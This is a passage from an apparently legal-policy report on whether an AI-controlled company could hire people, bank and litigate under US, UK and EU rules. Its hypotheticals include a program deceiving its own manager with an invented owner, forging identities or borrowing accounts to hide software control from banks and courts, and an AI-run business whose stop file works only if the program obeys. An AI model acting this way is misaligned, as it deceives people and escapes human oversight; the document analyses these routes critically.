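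Several countries have rules against hidden control of a company's directors. The UK Companies Act defines a "shadow director" as a person whose instructions the directors are accustomed to follow, and requires disclosure of who that is. Australia and New Zealand have similar provisions. But a shadow director has to be a person, and software isn't one. If Birch were British, the natural candidate would be Alder, its parent company. It is normal for a parent to instruct its subsidiary's directors, and the UK act exempts parents from being shadow directors for the purpose of directors' general duties. Disclosure would therefore identify another company, not the program.

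A hired person can also steal. Human-run firms limit this risk by capping what one person may sign for, requiring a second signature, or paying only on proof of the work. A sole director is a greater danger than a shop worker because outsiders can often rely on her signature. Hale might sell Birch's stock to an honest buyer before Alder found out, and Birch might never get it back. A power of attorney would not prevent this, since it lets Alder act in Hale's name but does not stop Hale from acting.

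Replacing a worker gets around a refusal and limits further theft, but it can't undo a disclosure, such as Hale telling the bank or a journalist that no human seems to be giving the orders. The company could reduce this risk by telling each person only what the job requires, as many employers do. Most couriers and warehouse workers would never have reason to wonder whether a human is in charge. The director, the lawyer and the bookkeeper see much more, and they are also the hardest to do without.

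### Is it still an AI-controlled company if a hired person has real discretion?

LoPucki's two tests for an algorithmic entity don't quite agree. The first rules out human participation in the company's decisions, while the second allows human directors who only follow instructions. Taken literally, the first test would exclude Birch, since a director who signs a resolution participates in the decision. The tests are consistent only if "participation" means exercising judgment rather than just following instructions.

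Even then, the first test is too strict to be useful, because almost any company of some size depends on human judgment. A trial lawyer decides which witness to call, and a shop manager decides whom to put on the Saturday shift. Shareholders who let a chief executive run everything still control the company if they can dismiss her. Likewise, software can give its staff wide discretion and remain in control, as long as it can take that discretion back.

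Under Swiss law, the managing directors of an LLC have duties that the owners cannot take away, including the overall management of the company. The directors therefore have the right to overrule the software while they are in office, although the owners can remove them.

A person can also gain the practical ability without any such right. Suppose Birch's operations manager holds the only passwords to the server that runs the software, or is the only person the suppliers will deal with. Alder can formally dismiss him at any time, but in practice he could switch the program off or take the business for himself.

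He would not fully meet the definition of a human controller, because he has no right to do either, but it would be misleading to call the software securely in control. The right to dismiss someone also helps little if the software cannot tell when to use it. A program that accepts its accountant's reports with no way to check them has in effect handed that part of the business to the accountant. An AI-controlled company therefore needs ways to verify work as well as the power to dismiss people. The more it relies on one trusted person, the weaker its claim to be AI-controlled.

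### Can AI agents already hire people?

LoPucki and Bayern assumed that software could hire people online. In February 2026 a website called RentAHuman opened for that purpose. According to Built In's *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’*, the site took a day and a half to build with AI-assisted programming. People list their skills and hourly rates, and an AI agent can connect to the site without a human using a browser.

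The site supervises work much like Bayern's vending machine network. According to RentAHuman's *Hire humans for any task*, the customer describes the task and the proof required, then chooses a nearby person or lets an AI agent choose. The money stays in escrow until the customer approves the proof. Built In reports that workers receive cryptocurrency, so a hirer might not need a bank account.

By the company's own count, many people are offering to work. The founder's profile in Y Combinator's *RentAHuman* lists 500,000 users and $20,000 in monthly recurring revenue within two weeks. By early December 2026, the homepage advertised more than 787,000 profiles but not how many tasks had been completed.

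There is much less evidence of actual hiring. For *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, Mehta and Deshkumar (2026) collected all 303 public listings on February 20. Together, these offered 12,049 places for workers at a median price of $25 each. They report that 0.8 percent of the places were filled, but elsewhere in the paper they count 295 filled places, which would be 2.4 percent. Of the 37 listings marked "completed", 35 showed no worker in any place, so the label is poor evidence that anyone did the work. One of the researchers applied for a job following an Instagram page, followed it and sent a screenshot, but was neither accepted nor paid.

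The German newspaper Die Zeit reached a harsher conclusion, according to Artificial Studio's *The AI story that was too good to be true* (2026), a blog post by a company that sells AI tools. A researcher named Christopher Helm had found the site's internal data unprotected. Every profile showed zero bookings, and more than 400,000 of the 500,000 profiles were duplicates. The zero bookings could be consistent with Mehta and Deshkumar's count of filled places, because a booking through a worker's profile may be separate from an application to a listing. The founder's revenue figure is also possible without any completed jobs, because the site sold workers a "verification" badge for $10 a month, and 2,000 subscribers would bring in $20,000 a month.

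The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents* reports that Reece Rogers, a WIRED reporter, spent two days offering his labor at $5 an hour and earned nothing. No AI agent approached him, so he applied for jobs himself. An agent called Adi offered him $110 to deliver flowers and marketing material for an AI startup, and sent him ten messages in 24 hours when he hesitated. Software can evidently follow up with a worker repeatedly, but in this case the messages did not result in a delivery.

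By late spring the site had more listings, but most came from accounts labeled as human. In *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings*, YeckehZaare (2026) examined 981 listings from May 31, all but one from RentAHuman, and counted 779 as real tasks. Of these, 676 carried a human label and 72 carried an AI agent or bot label, with the 72 posted under only 20 displayed names. Customers had cancelled 404 of the 779. Rival sites had almost no listings. Human Pages had one and GoHireHumans had none, and in August Human Pages had none and GoHireHumans had four.

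The labels are a weak guide to who was hiring. In February, Mehta and Deshkumar found that 99 of the 303 listings had arrived through software channels rather than the website, yet the site labeled all 99 as human. People can use software channels too, so the 99 may not all be the work of AI agents. Still, a worker on the site had no reliable way to tell whether the employer was a person. This would help an AI-controlled company pass as human-run, but a worker who signs for a parcel or orders supplies without knowing the principal's name may end up personally bound.

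Even a genuine AI agent on the site is unlikely to be working for an AI-controlled company. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) notes that a company or developer is usually behind it. A few listings show what unsupervised delegation could look like. One, from an account connected through a software channel, was for delivering an item to a named person in Barcelona at an exact time. Another gave the explanation "I need a body" and offered $90 for the design of a robot shell.

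Such a site is best suited to the tasks in the table that require a body. Physical action featured in 75 percent of the listings with an AI agent or bot label, compared with 45 percent of those with a human label. Requests for a photo as proof appeared in 57 percent and 35 percent respectively. YeckehZaare treats these differences as unconfirmed, because much of the sample comes from a few accounts and one category, research fieldwork. Software can easily use photos to check that someone has put up a sign or visited a shop, but they are of little use for checking whether a director has read a contract properly.

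An AI-controlled company could hire people without these marketplaces, because courier firms, staffing agencies and registered agents already take orders online from companies. In experiments covered in a later section, AI agents hired staff for real businesses. For a director or a potential witness, the company would need someone who stays for months and is willing to put their name on documents. The RentAHuman figures mostly cover short errands, so they provide little evidence of how easily software could find such a person.

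## Could an AI-controlled company open and keep a bank account?

An AI-controlled company could probably open a US bank account without anyone lying, but only if it employed a human who really managed the business. A figurehead would not be enough, because the bank must obtain the name of a person with significant responsibility for running the company, and someone has to vouch that this information is correct.

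This general requirement did not yet exist when Bayern wrote in 2014 that a zero-member LLC could open a bank account. The Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), which writes anti-money-laundering rules for US banks, published the requirement in May 2016 and gave banks until May 2018 to comply.

### What must a US bank find out?

The bank starts with the company itself and collects its name, address and tax number. An AI-controlled company can supply the first two as easily as any other firm. The bank must then identify the humans behind it. FinCEN's *CDD Rule Consolidated FAQs* (2026) explains that two kinds of people count as beneficial owners:

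- **Ownership:** each individual, "if any", who directly or indirectly owns 25 percent or more of the company.
- **Control:** one individual with "significant responsibility to control, manage, or direct" it, such as a chief executive, treasurer or managing member.

A company therefore has between one and five beneficial owners. The bank records each person's name, date of birth, address and Social Security number or, for a foreigner, a passport number or similar identifier. It also verifies that each person is who the company says they are.

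A company may have no owner to report under the ownership test. In a firm with five equal partners, for example, nobody reaches the 25 percent threshold. Nonprofit corporations have no owners in the usual sense, and according to eCFR's *Beneficial ownership requirements for legal entity customers*, the official online text of the rule, they face only the control test. FinCEN treats the two tests as independent, so a company must always name someone who runs it, even if it has no owner to report.

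Banks don't have to investigate the answers deeply. The person who opens the account, who need not be an owner or manager, certifies them to the best of their knowledge. The bank may rely on the certification unless it knows of facts that would reasonably cast doubt on it. It has to check that the named manager is a real person with that name, but not that this person actually manages the company.

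But a bank may set stricter rules of its own. Banks often ask an LLC for its operating agreement, and an agreement that required the company to follow a program's output would reveal the arrangement to anyone who read it.

Recent changes have left both tests in place. *Fincen moves to rewrite banks' due diligence requirements* (Sanneh, 2026) notes that the administration has eliminated most reporting of US companies' owners to the government, which a later section covers. This makes the bank's own questions more important. In February 2026 FinCEN let banks ask them less often, and on November 17 it proposed making this permanent.

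The November proposal would make two other changes, according to WilmerHale's *FinCEN Proposes Revisions to Beneficial Owner Information Collection* (2026). For a beneficial owner, banks could no longer accept an individual taxpayer identification number in place of a Social Security number. The tax authority issues these taxpayer numbers to people who cannot get a Social Security number. The proposal would also confirm that banks may ask about immigration status and permission to work where other risk factors justify it. Comments are due by January 19, 2027. If FinCEN adopts these changes, an AI-controlled company would have somewhat fewer people it could hire as the manager it names to the bank.

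### A zero-member LLC at the bank

Suppose Northfield LLC has no members and its operating agreement treats a program's output as the company's decisions. The program hires Owen Price to open a checking account. When the bank asks who owns 25 percent or more of Northfield, Price can truthfully answer that nobody does.

The result would be the same for two LLCs that own each other. To find indirect owners, a bank multiplies the shares along each chain of companies and adds up the results. Someone who owns half of a company that owns 40 percent of the customer has a 20 percent share of the customer. In Bayern and LoPucki's pair of LLCs, the chain never reaches a human, so every individual's share is zero.

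Price then has to name one human under the control test. Suppose his contract resembles those of the nominee directors in the previous section, so that he signs what the program sends him and resigns on request. FinCEN expects a high-level official who is "responsible for how the organization is run" and has access to a range of information about its daily operations. Price has neither that responsibility nor that access, so he can't truthfully name himself. FinCEN also says that a company may not offer a nominee in place of its real owner. Naming the founder, who has left, would be false too, and knowingly lying to a bank can be a federal crime.

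If Price did make the final decisions, he could truthfully name himself, but then Northfield would not be AI-controlled. So it seems either a human controls the company or the statement to the bank is false.

Naming another company as manager probably wouldn't help. Under FinCEN's guidance on investment funds, when a fund's manager is itself a company, the bank should identify an individual who controls, manages or directs that company. If a bank applied the same approach to two LLCs that managed each other, it would find no such individual at either one.

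### Is a manager without the final say enough?

The rule requires someone with significant responsibility to control, manage or direct the company, and its examples include vice presidents. A bank may therefore accept a vice president, whom the president can overrule, or a chief executive, whom the board can dismiss. The dilemma depends on reading "control" as final authority, which the rule does not require.

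Suppose instead that Northfield hires Price as general manager. He chooses suppliers, hires the warehouse staff, sees the accounts and sets prices within a budget. The program can reverse any of his decisions and dismiss him. Price can now truthfully say that he is responsible for how the business runs. Northfield is still AI-controlled, because the program can take back any discretion it gives him.

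On the wording alone, a real manager seems to satisfy the control test. A regulator might object that FinCEN wants the "ultimate" beneficial owner and that Price is standing in for a hidden controller, but the rule requires banks to identify individuals, and Northfield has no other individual to hide. The objection would be stronger if the founder still gave the program its orders. A bank that learned the whole story could still refuse Northfield, since the rule sets a minimum and does not entitle anyone to an account.

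This solution requires a capable person who will put their name and Social Security number on the bank's records, and that person will learn a great deal about who gives the orders. Giving the manager more real authority makes the statement to the bank safer but the software's control less secure.

The program might also lie to Price, telling him that a wealthy owner named Mrs. Lane runs Northfield from abroad and prefers email. If he believed this and named her to the bank, he would be certifying, to the best of his knowledge, an answer that was false. He might not have committed a crime, but the company would have deceived the bank through him. The bank would still ask for Mrs. Lane's date of birth and identification, so the program would need a forged identity or a real person willing to lend hers.

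### The tax authority asks for more

A company normally needs a tax number before it can open an account. The application must name a "responsible party", who is harder to find than the manager named to the bank. The IRS's *Responsible parties and nominees* requires this person to own or control the company and to manage its funds and assets, directly or indirectly. Elsewhere the IRS uses the phrase "ultimate effective control". Price has significant responsibility, but the program can overrule him, so it is doubtful that he has ultimate control.

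Price's best argument comes from the IRS's own example of a corporation, whose responsible party is usually its principal officer. The IRS accepts presidents of ordinary corporations even though they answer to a board. Price could rely on this example if Northfield were a corporation and he were its president, with real power over its money. He could not rely on it as a nominee, because the IRS expressly excludes nominees. If Northfield applied before its founder withdrew, it would still have to report who replaced her.

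The IRS also makes it slower to set up companies in bulk. It no longer lets an entity use its own tax number to obtain more numbers, and the IRS's *Instructions for Form SS-4* (2025) limits each responsible party to one new number a day. A program copying its company many times would need a human for each application, although one willing person could still supply 365 numbers a year.

### What if a British or European bank finds no owner?

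The European Union's anti-money-laundering regulation, which applies from July 2027, sets out what a bank must do when it can't find any human who owns or controls a company. Under the article *Identification and verification of the identity of customers and beneficial owners* (2024), a bank that has exhausted all possible means of finding such a person must record that it identified no beneficial owner. It must then identify all the company's senior managing officials and normally must also verify who they are.

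Northfield's manager could therefore be named as a manager without being presented as its controller. *Information on senior managing officials* (2026), a draft standard from AMLA, the EU's new anti-money-laundering authority, would require banks to collect the same information about these managers as about owners. The EU's method makes it easier to answer honestly than the US rule does, but it also leaves a written record that no owner or controller was found. That record would give the bank a reason to look again, but it would not prove that software was in charge, because a human-run company with scattered shareholders might have the same one.

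The bank has to search more widely before it reaches that point. Under the same regulation, the European Union counts anyone who owns 25 percent or more of the company, or controls it by other means, as a beneficial owner. Control includes the ability to "impose relevant decisions within the legal entity". A founder who had given up her shares but could still rewrite the program would probably qualify. The bank must also record which directors or shareholders are nominees.

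Under the regulation, a bank with doubts about a customer's ownership must not check the managers' identities if doing so might alert the customer to those doubts, and it must record the steps it took instead. An AI-controlled company might therefore take the lack of further questions as a sign of success when the bank had become suspicious.

Similarly, a British bank that cannot find the beneficial owner turns to the senior person responsible for managing the company, and keeps written records of its search. *Testing customer due diligence*, a government manual for inspectors who supervise these checks, tells them to consider whether a named owner really exercises control and to ask whether the person acts in their own name or on the instructions of "an undisclosed third party". A program is not a party in law, but a nominee owner asked this directly would struggle to give an honest answer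 that satisfied the inspector.

### After the account opens

Northfield's founder can open an account more easily than Price can. She can open it while she is still the only member and truthfully name herself under both tests. After she withdraws, the bank still has a certificate that was accurate when she signed it.

Under the original rule, a bank had to identify a company's beneficial owners again each time the company opened another account. FinCEN relaxed this in February 2026. A bank now has to identify them only when the company opens its first account there, when the bank knows of facts that reasonably call the earlier answers into question, or when its own risk procedures require it. Banks may keep the stricter practice. A routine review doesn't by itself require a bank to ask again, so a company with one uneventful account might go years without being asked about its owners again.

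But the founder can't simply disappear from the bank's records. If she remains the authorized signatory, she can still move the money, so the software does not securely control the company. If Northfield replaces her, the bank learns of the change and will ask who the new signatory is. According to FinCEN, a bank that finds the beneficial owners may have changed entirely must identify any new ones and verify their identities. Northfield would then have to say who controls it, and could no longer name its founder. Many account contracts also require customers to report such changes, so staying silent could be a breach.

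Banks must also understand what each business relationship is for, watch for payments that don't fit, and report suspicious ones to the government. They do this to detect crime, not to find out whether software runs a company. Many human-run firms pay suppliers automatically overnight, so the timing of Northfield's payments would reveal little.

An unusual payment is riskier because the bank may ask about it. Suppose Northfield, which told the bank it rents out warehouse space, suddenly sends most of its cash to a company with no obvious connection to warehouses. A bank employee might call Price and ask why. Price can explain a delivery or a repair bill from his own knowledge, but he may not know why the program made this transfer. The program could send him an explanation to read out, as a head office might, but if the bank asked to speak to whoever made the decision, Northfield would have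 nobody to put on the phone.

The bank wouldn't need proof to act. FinCEN's guidance, as excerpted on regalert.today, says a bank that reasonably suspects a customer of evading the ownership questions should consider refusing the account, closing it or filing a suspicious activity report. Federal law forbids the bank to tell the customer about such a report. If the bank closed the account, Northfield might be told only that it had 30 days to move its money.

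Human-run firms lose accounts this way too, but their owners can often explain themselves to another bank. If Northfield tried this, that bank would ask the same question about who controls the company. The first bank must keep Northfield's identifying information for five years after the account closes, so an investigator could compare what the company told each bank.

It is unclear whether banks will look more or less closely at their customers in future. Greenberg Traurig's *FinCEN Proposes Reforms to AML/CFT Program Requirements* (2026) describes an April proposal that would have banks focus more on higher-risk customers. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC, 2026), which supervises many US banks, announced that its chairman, Travis Hill, welcomed the November proposal partly because it would let banks concentrate on the greatest threats. A small warehouse business might therefore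 attract less attention, but a bank that noticed nobody owned it would have good reason to treat it as higher risk. In Britain, the *Money Laundering, Terrorist Financing and Transfer of Funds Regulations 2017* also require banks to repeat their checks on existing customers at appropriate times, according to risk.

### Could software invent the human?

An AI-controlled company might try to pass a bank's identity checks with an invented person. US banks can verify a beneficial owner without a branch visit, so they depend partly on spotting fake documents and faces.

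Officials regard this as a weakness. In November 2024 FinCEN warned banks that reports of suspected deepfakes (AI-made or AI-altered images, audio and video), including false identity documents, had been increasing since 2023. The same month Entrust, which sells identity checks and so has a commercial interest in the problem, reported an average of one deepfake attempt every five minutes and a 244 percent rise in digital document forgeries in a year. Its figures cover only the attempts it detected, so they don't show how many succeeded. They are also two years old, and image generators have improved since then.

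Even a perfect forgery would be a poor choice for a company meant to last, because the company would be committing identity fraud instead of making an arguable statement about who manages it. A real employee with real duties would pass the bank's identity checks and could visit the branch if the bank later asked to see him, which an invented manager couldn't do.

### Doing without a bank account

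The company could avoid some of these questions by using another way to pay. The alternatives differ mainly in whom a bank or payment firm has identified.

| Route | Person identified | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin that the software holds itself | Nobody | Many suppliers and workers want ordinary money |
| Stablecoins that the software holds itself | Nobody at the wallet, but exchanges and issuers identify their own customers | The issuer may be able to freeze them |
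| Account or card sold for AI agents | Normally the customer who signed up | The customer or provider can cut off access |
| A human's own account | That human | The human can take the money or close the account |
| Credit for a particular purchase | The company, but not always its owners | The money goes only to the seller |

Bitcoin is the only one of these that Bayern analyzed in 2014. Anyone who has the private key, a secret number that authorizes payments, can spend the coins without giving the network a name, so the software in his vending machine example could manage without a bank. He pointed out that a bank could in theory also treat anyone who knew a passcode as the owner of an account. The identity rules stop banks from doing this, but they don't apply to the bitcoin network itself.

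Bayern's argument works best for an online business whose customers and suppliers all accept bitcoin. The automated storage service described earlier might be able to operate this way. Northfield would find it harder, because its landlord and electricity company probably want dollars. To get dollars, it would normally go to an exchange, which has to identify its customers, so Northfield would again face questions about who is behind it.

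The new EU regulation extends these checks to transfers between exchanges and private wallets, which people hold without a provider. Exchanges and similar firms must assess the risk of these transfers and take at least one precaution, such as identifying the person at the other end, asking where the coins came from or monitoring the transfers more closely. The EU's anti-money-laundering authority must publish detailed guidance by July 10, 2027. A company with a private wallet could still pay another private wallet directly, but it might have to identify itself when it paid someone who used an exchange.

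A company that wants to avoid bitcoin's price swings could hold stablecoins, which are digital tokens that the issuer promises to redeem for a fixed amount of ordinary money, usually one dollar. Software can hold them in its own wallet, as it can bitcoin. Unlike bitcoin, though, a stablecoin has a company behind it. The GENIUS Act, a US law of July 2025, brings issuers under anti-money-laundering rules and requires them to be able to freeze tokens in response to a lawful order. An AI-controlled company that relied on stablecoins would therefore avoid the bank's questions but could still lose access to its money.

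### Accounts and cards for AI agents

Some firms now sell payment services that make it easy for AI agents to spend money that belongs to someone else. In *We Gave GPT 5.6 Sol a Real Business*, an experiment described in a later section, Bottleneck Labs gave an AI agent $250 in a Meow checking account and a $100 virtual Visa card from AgentCard. Grasshopper Bank provided the account behind Meow's service.

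The agent had trouble paying for a $99.50 service. It created a virtual card through Meow but could not retrieve the security code because that part of Meow's system was broken. Its AgentCard session had expired, and when it logged back in with the wrong email address, it found an empty wallet. It then tried a bank transfer through the payment company Stripe, but the lab had given it software keys for Meow and not the bank account login. Finally, it emailed the seller for transfer instructions. Its balance ended the day $99.50 lower, so a payment evidently went through.

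These were mostly technical faults, and other software may not have them. The missing login matters more, because the lab supplied the account and kept a form of access that the agent did not have. The agent was therefore spending from an account that humans could take back. A bank that had identified the lab would have a correct answer to its questions, even if the agent chose every payment.

Running Unattended's *A business with nobody at the desk*, a website written by an AI that runs a small online business, describes a simpler arrangement. The human owner set up the accounts, including "bank-side things an AI legally can't do", and supplied a prepaid card with $100 on it. Customers pay through Stripe. According to the site's log, the card's limit works whether or not the program obeys it, while the emergency stop is a file that, when the program runs in the cloud, works only if the program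 obeys it.

Both businesses are AI-run rather than AI-controlled, because a person who holds the account can usually stop the payments. If the account is in that person's own name, the bank will also treat the money as theirs. A founder could promise never to interfere, but the business would depend on the founder keeping that promise, and the founder's creditors might try to seize the balance. Borrowing a friend's account would hide an AI-controlled company from the bank, but it would also put the company's money under the friend's control.

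The US rule also exempts some credit from the beneficial ownership check. According to eCFR, the exemptions include store credit of up to $50,000 for retail goods, and equipment finance where the lender pays the seller directly. Northfield might be able to finance a forklift this way without naming anyone who controls it, though the lender would still want to know who the borrower was and how it would repay. The equipment exemption does not cover an account that can pay other people.

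### Schemes that identify the AI agent

Payment companies have a different problem from banks, because a seller needs to know whether software trying to buy something is a customer's assistant or a bot with a stolen card. Mastercard, Visa and Google each introduced a scheme for this in 2025. Mastercard's Agent Pay registers AI agents and gives them payment tokens in place of the card number. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol lets an agent sign its messages cryptographically, so a shop can check that Visa recognizes the agent. Google's Agent Payments Protocol attaches a signed record of what the user authorized, such as a price limit.

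An honest AI-controlled company could use such a scheme, but the seller would then know that software was making the purchase. This would not distinguish the company from human-run firms, which use the same tools. The schemes are designed to show which agent is paying and that its user gave permission. When the user is a company, they do not show whether a human controls it.

Northfield's program could in principle give that permission as the company and then make the purchase as the company's AI agent, and the signed record would be accurate. The seller would know that Northfield had authorized the payment, but would have to rely on whatever Northfield's bank or card issuer had learned about the people behind the company.

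## Could an AI-controlled company sue, defend itself and give evidence in court?

An AI-controlled company can sue and defend itself through a hired lawyer, as other companies do. Giving evidence is harder, because a human has to testify on the company's behalf. If the other side asks who makes the company's decisions, that person is under oath and must either disclose that software makes them or lie.

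Suppose Northfield LLC, the memberless company from the previous section, agrees to store 600 pallets of furniture for an importer called Dunmore for a year. Four months later, another customer offers more for the space. Northfield's program accepts and gives Dunmore a week to remove its furniture. Dunmore has to pay for emergency storage elsewhere and sues Northfield for $180,000. Owen Price is still Northfield's general manager, with real duties but no final say.

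### Getting into court

Someone delivers the court papers to Northfield's registered agent, who scans them and emails them to the company. Software can read them as easily as a person can. In federal court, Northfield normally has 21 days to respond.

Neither the program nor Price can file the response. Writing for the Supreme Court in *Rowland v. California Men's Colony, Unit II Men's Advisory Council*, Souter (1993) restated the old rule that a company may appear in federal court "only through licensed counsel". The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin (2004) explained that the rule applies even when the person seeking to represent the company is its president and major stockholder. A human owner would therefore need a lawyer too, so Dunmore could not tell from Northfield's use of one whether a human runs the company.

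Courts enforce the rule strictly. In a decision on FindLaw, an appeals court dismissed the appeal of a company called Fabross because the man who signed it was not a lawyer. A company that can't afford a lawyer gets little help. In *Rowland*, a prisoners' association wanted to sue without paying court fees, and the Supreme Court held that only human beings qualify to do so. In *Zamzam v. Commissioner IRS* (2002), the Fourth Circuit applied this to a doctor's company, refused to appoint a lawyer for it and dismissed its appeal. If Northfield ran out of money, it could lose a case it had good grounds to win.

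Small claims are an exception in some states. In Wisconsin, for example, a non-lawyer may appear for a company in small claims court, so Price could go himself. In England, an employee can represent a company at trial even in larger cases if the company authorizes it and the court gives permission, but the employee must be a person.

Federal courts may also ask about ownership at the start. They can usually hear an ordinary contract dispute only if the two sides are citizens of different states, and they treat an LLC as a citizen of every state its members belong to, so each side must file a statement naming those members. Northfield has no members to name, and it is unclear what a judge would do. The judge might dismiss the case, leaving Dunmore to sue again in state court. Two LLCs that own each other would cause similar trouble, because each company's citizenship would depend on the other's.

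A proposed amendment would also require parties to disclose any business organization that directly or indirectly owns 10 percent or more of them, according to *Federal Rules* (2025), a notice from AAJ, an association of trial lawyers. Two LLCs that own each other would each have to name the other, but neither would have to disclose that software controls it.

Northfield can sue more easily than it can defend itself, because it can choose which cases to bring. If a customer owes $4,000 in storage fees and never responds to the lawsuit, Northfield can win without anyone questioning Price. A customer who did respond might use Scherer's argument against memberless LLCs to ask the court to dismiss the case, but that would be a weak defense if Northfield had merely dissolved.

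### Who tells the lawyer what to do?

The lawyer's client is Northfield itself. Under the Kansas 12th Judicial District's *Rule 1.13 Organization as Client*, which follows a national model, a lawyer represents an organization "acting through its duly authorized constituents". These are normally people such as officers, directors and employees. Price is one of them, so he can instruct the lawyer on anything within his authority.

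Suppose Dunmore offers to settle for $120,000. Only the client can accept, and Price may not spend more than $20,000 on his own, so the program accepts and Price tells the lawyer. The lawyer can probably rely on him, since managers in large companies often pass on decisions that someone else made. But a careful lawyer would want to see the document that authorized the decision, which at Northfield is the operating agreement, and would probably find out about the software from it.

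It is less clear whether the lawyer could take instructions directly from the program. The best argument for allowing this is that the operating agreement makes the program's output the company's decision, and the lawyer's duty is to the company. But the professional rules assume that the lawyer can talk to people at the company. If a lawyer learns that an officer or employee is breaking the law in a way likely to seriously harm the company, the lawyer must act in the company's best interest. Usually that means reporting the violation to someone more senior, and if necessary to the company's highest authority, which at Northfield would be the program. If the illegal conduct came from the program, the lawyer would have nobody above it to tell and might have to resign.

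A cautious lawyer would therefore insist on dealing with Price. A later section covers Delaware's draft bill, which would set its own rule on who may sue on behalf of an AIC.

Recent bar opinions mostly deal with lawyers' own use of AI, so they don't settle the question. Oregon State Bar's *Chatbots and AI Agent Communications* (2026) allows law firms to use AI agents to talk to prospective clients, but warns that an agent might send an engagement letter without consulting the lawyer. It advises lawyers to interview prospective clients before going ahead, so Northfield would probably need Price for the interview too.

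*New Oregon State Bar Opinion on Using AI Agents for Client Intake* (2026), an article on the Washington State Bar blog NWSidebar, notes that the opinion has lawyers supervise the company that provides the AI agent, instead of treating the agent as the lawyer's assistant. By analogy, a lawyer would treat Northfield's program as the company's equipment rather than one of its people.

A New York City Bar opinion from December 2025 comes closer to the problem because it considers clients as well as lawyers who use AI to record and summarize their conversations (Diaz and Forbes, 2026, *Ethical Ramifications of Using AI in Attorney Client Conversations*). But a client who uses AI to take notes still makes their own decisions.

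Lawyers must also find out something about their clients. In 2023 the American Bar Association (ABA) amended its model rules to require lawyers to "inquire into and assess" the facts of each case before accepting it, mainly because criminals had used unwitting lawyers to launder money. How closely a lawyer must look depends partly on who an entity's beneficial owners are. Each state decides whether to adopt the change. The D.C. Bar Rules of Professional Conduct Review Committee's *Final Report for Public Comment* (2026) lists six that have adopted something similar: Arizona, Maryland, Massachusetts, North Dakota, Oregon and Wyoming. Minnesota had not done so by July 2025, according to Wernz (2025) in *Quandaries & Quagmires*.

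These duties are looser than a bank's, since the D.C. committee says that some clients need no inquiry. If the lawyer did ask, Price could say that Northfield has no owner. That would be a reason to ask more questions, but a lawyer has to turn a client away only for specific reasons, such as a request for help with a crime or fraud, and Northfield would be asking for help defending a contract claim.

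The lawyer would also usually have to keep what they learned about the software confidential. But a lawyer may not knowingly present false testimony, so the lawyer could not help Price lie about it.

### What Dunmore can ask to see

Before trial, each side can demand relevant documents from the other, a process called discovery. Dunmore will want the contract, the emails about the warehouse space and any record of why Northfield ended the deal. Northfield's records may be unusually detailed. A manager at another firm might have made the same decision over the phone and left no written record, but the program's logs might show that it compared the two customers' payments and chose the higher one.

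Northfield can't delete the logs once it expects a lawsuit. If it deleted them to keep them from Dunmore, the judge could tell the jury to assume that the logs would have hurt Northfield's case. Dunmore can also send Northfield written questions, such as who took part in the decision. Someone must sign the answers under oath on Northfield's behalf.

But Dunmore may not need to know who was in charge. A company that breaks a contract normally owes damages whatever its reasons, so Northfield could admit the breach and argue only about the cost of replacement storage. The judge might then disallow questions about who controls Northfield. Northfield could also settle, as most parties to civil lawsuits do. Settling would not look strange, because human-run firms often do it to keep embarrassing facts private, but Northfield might have to pay more than the claim was worth.

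The company could prepare for such disputes by putting an arbitration clause in every contract. Arbitration is private, and the parties usually have fewer chances than in court to question each other's witnesses before the hearing. Customers often see such clauses.

### The witness who speaks for the company

If the case continues, Dunmore can question Northfield itself at a deposition, an interview under oath before trial. Under federal Rule 30(b)(6), Dunmore lists the topics and Northfield must name one or more people to testify about them. The rule covers organizations "no matter what fictive concept" describes them, according to its official notes, quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Are You the Person Most Knowledgeable About PMK Discovery?* Northfield therefore can't escape the rule by having no members.

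JD Supra's *30(B)(6) Preparation Tips* explains that the rule exists to stop a company from sending a series of witnesses who each claim not to know the answer. The company must prepare someone to answer on its behalf, but that person doesn't need to have seen the events. Melissa Plunkett, a lawyer who has defended companies in product liability cases, writes that a company can name "almost anyone" who is well prepared.

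This part of the rule helps Northfield. Price could read the contract and the logs, talk to the warehouse staff and get any other information he needed from the program. He could then answer questions about dates, payments and pallets just as well as a witness from any other company could.

But in Michigan Auto Law (2016), a law firm's collection of rulings, courts require a company to make a good-faith effort to prepare its witness to testify "fully and nonevasively". The duty covers whatever the company can reasonably find out, not just what the witness already knows.

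Suppose Dunmore's lawyer asks Price who decided to end the contract. He has four obvious answers, none of which keeps the secret for long without a lie:

- **"I did."** This is perjury if he knows that the program decided.
- **"Northfield did."** This is true, but the lawyer will ask which person at Northfield.
- **"I don't know."** Northfield could have told him. The judge could order it to send a better-prepared witness and pay for the extra deposition.
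- **"A program did."** Dunmore now knows about the software.

If Price had made the decision himself, he could truthfully say so. But lawyers often begin a deposition by asking about the witness's job, including who the witness reports to, and that question would cause the same problem. Northfield's lawyer could object, but Price would normally have to answer anyway. Privilege may cover his conversations with the lawyer, but not the fact that software runs the company. A US company also has no right to remain silent.

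If the program had told Price about the invented Mrs. Lane, he would unknowingly give a false answer, and Dunmore's lawyer would ask to question her.

A human-run firm with a secret owner has some of the same difficulties, because its witness must also name the owner or lie. Unlike Northfield, though, it has a human owner who can come forward and testify, after which it is an ordinary company.

A judge can order the parties to keep parts of a deposition confidential for a good reason, so perhaps only Dunmore and its lawyers would learn the secret. But Dunmore could then use it as leverage, and the testimony might still come out at trial.

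### Could the software testify or pose as a person?

Northfield can't avoid the problem by having the program testify. Rule 603, as given in Counsel Stack's *Federal Rules of Evidence*, requires a witness to swear or affirm that they will testify truthfully, in a form "designed to impress that duty on the witness's conscience". The official notes in *Fed. R. Evid. 603* explain that the form is flexible, to suit atheists and children for example. They also state that perjury is a crime, but nobody can prosecute a program for it.

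The other side must also be able to challenge a witness. Federal judge Furman (2026) writes in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* that an AI process "cannot be cross-examined". His committee has drafted a rule for AI output that would count as expert opinion if it came from a person. The side offering such output would have to show that it was reliable, and would ordinarily need a human expert to explain how the system produced it. In May 2026 the committee revised the draft and set it aside for further study.

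Under that draft, Northfield would probably need an expert to use the program's estimate of what Dunmore's storage should have cost. Dunmore probably wouldn't need one to use a log entry showing that the program ended the contract, because the entry records what the company did and isn't an expert opinion.

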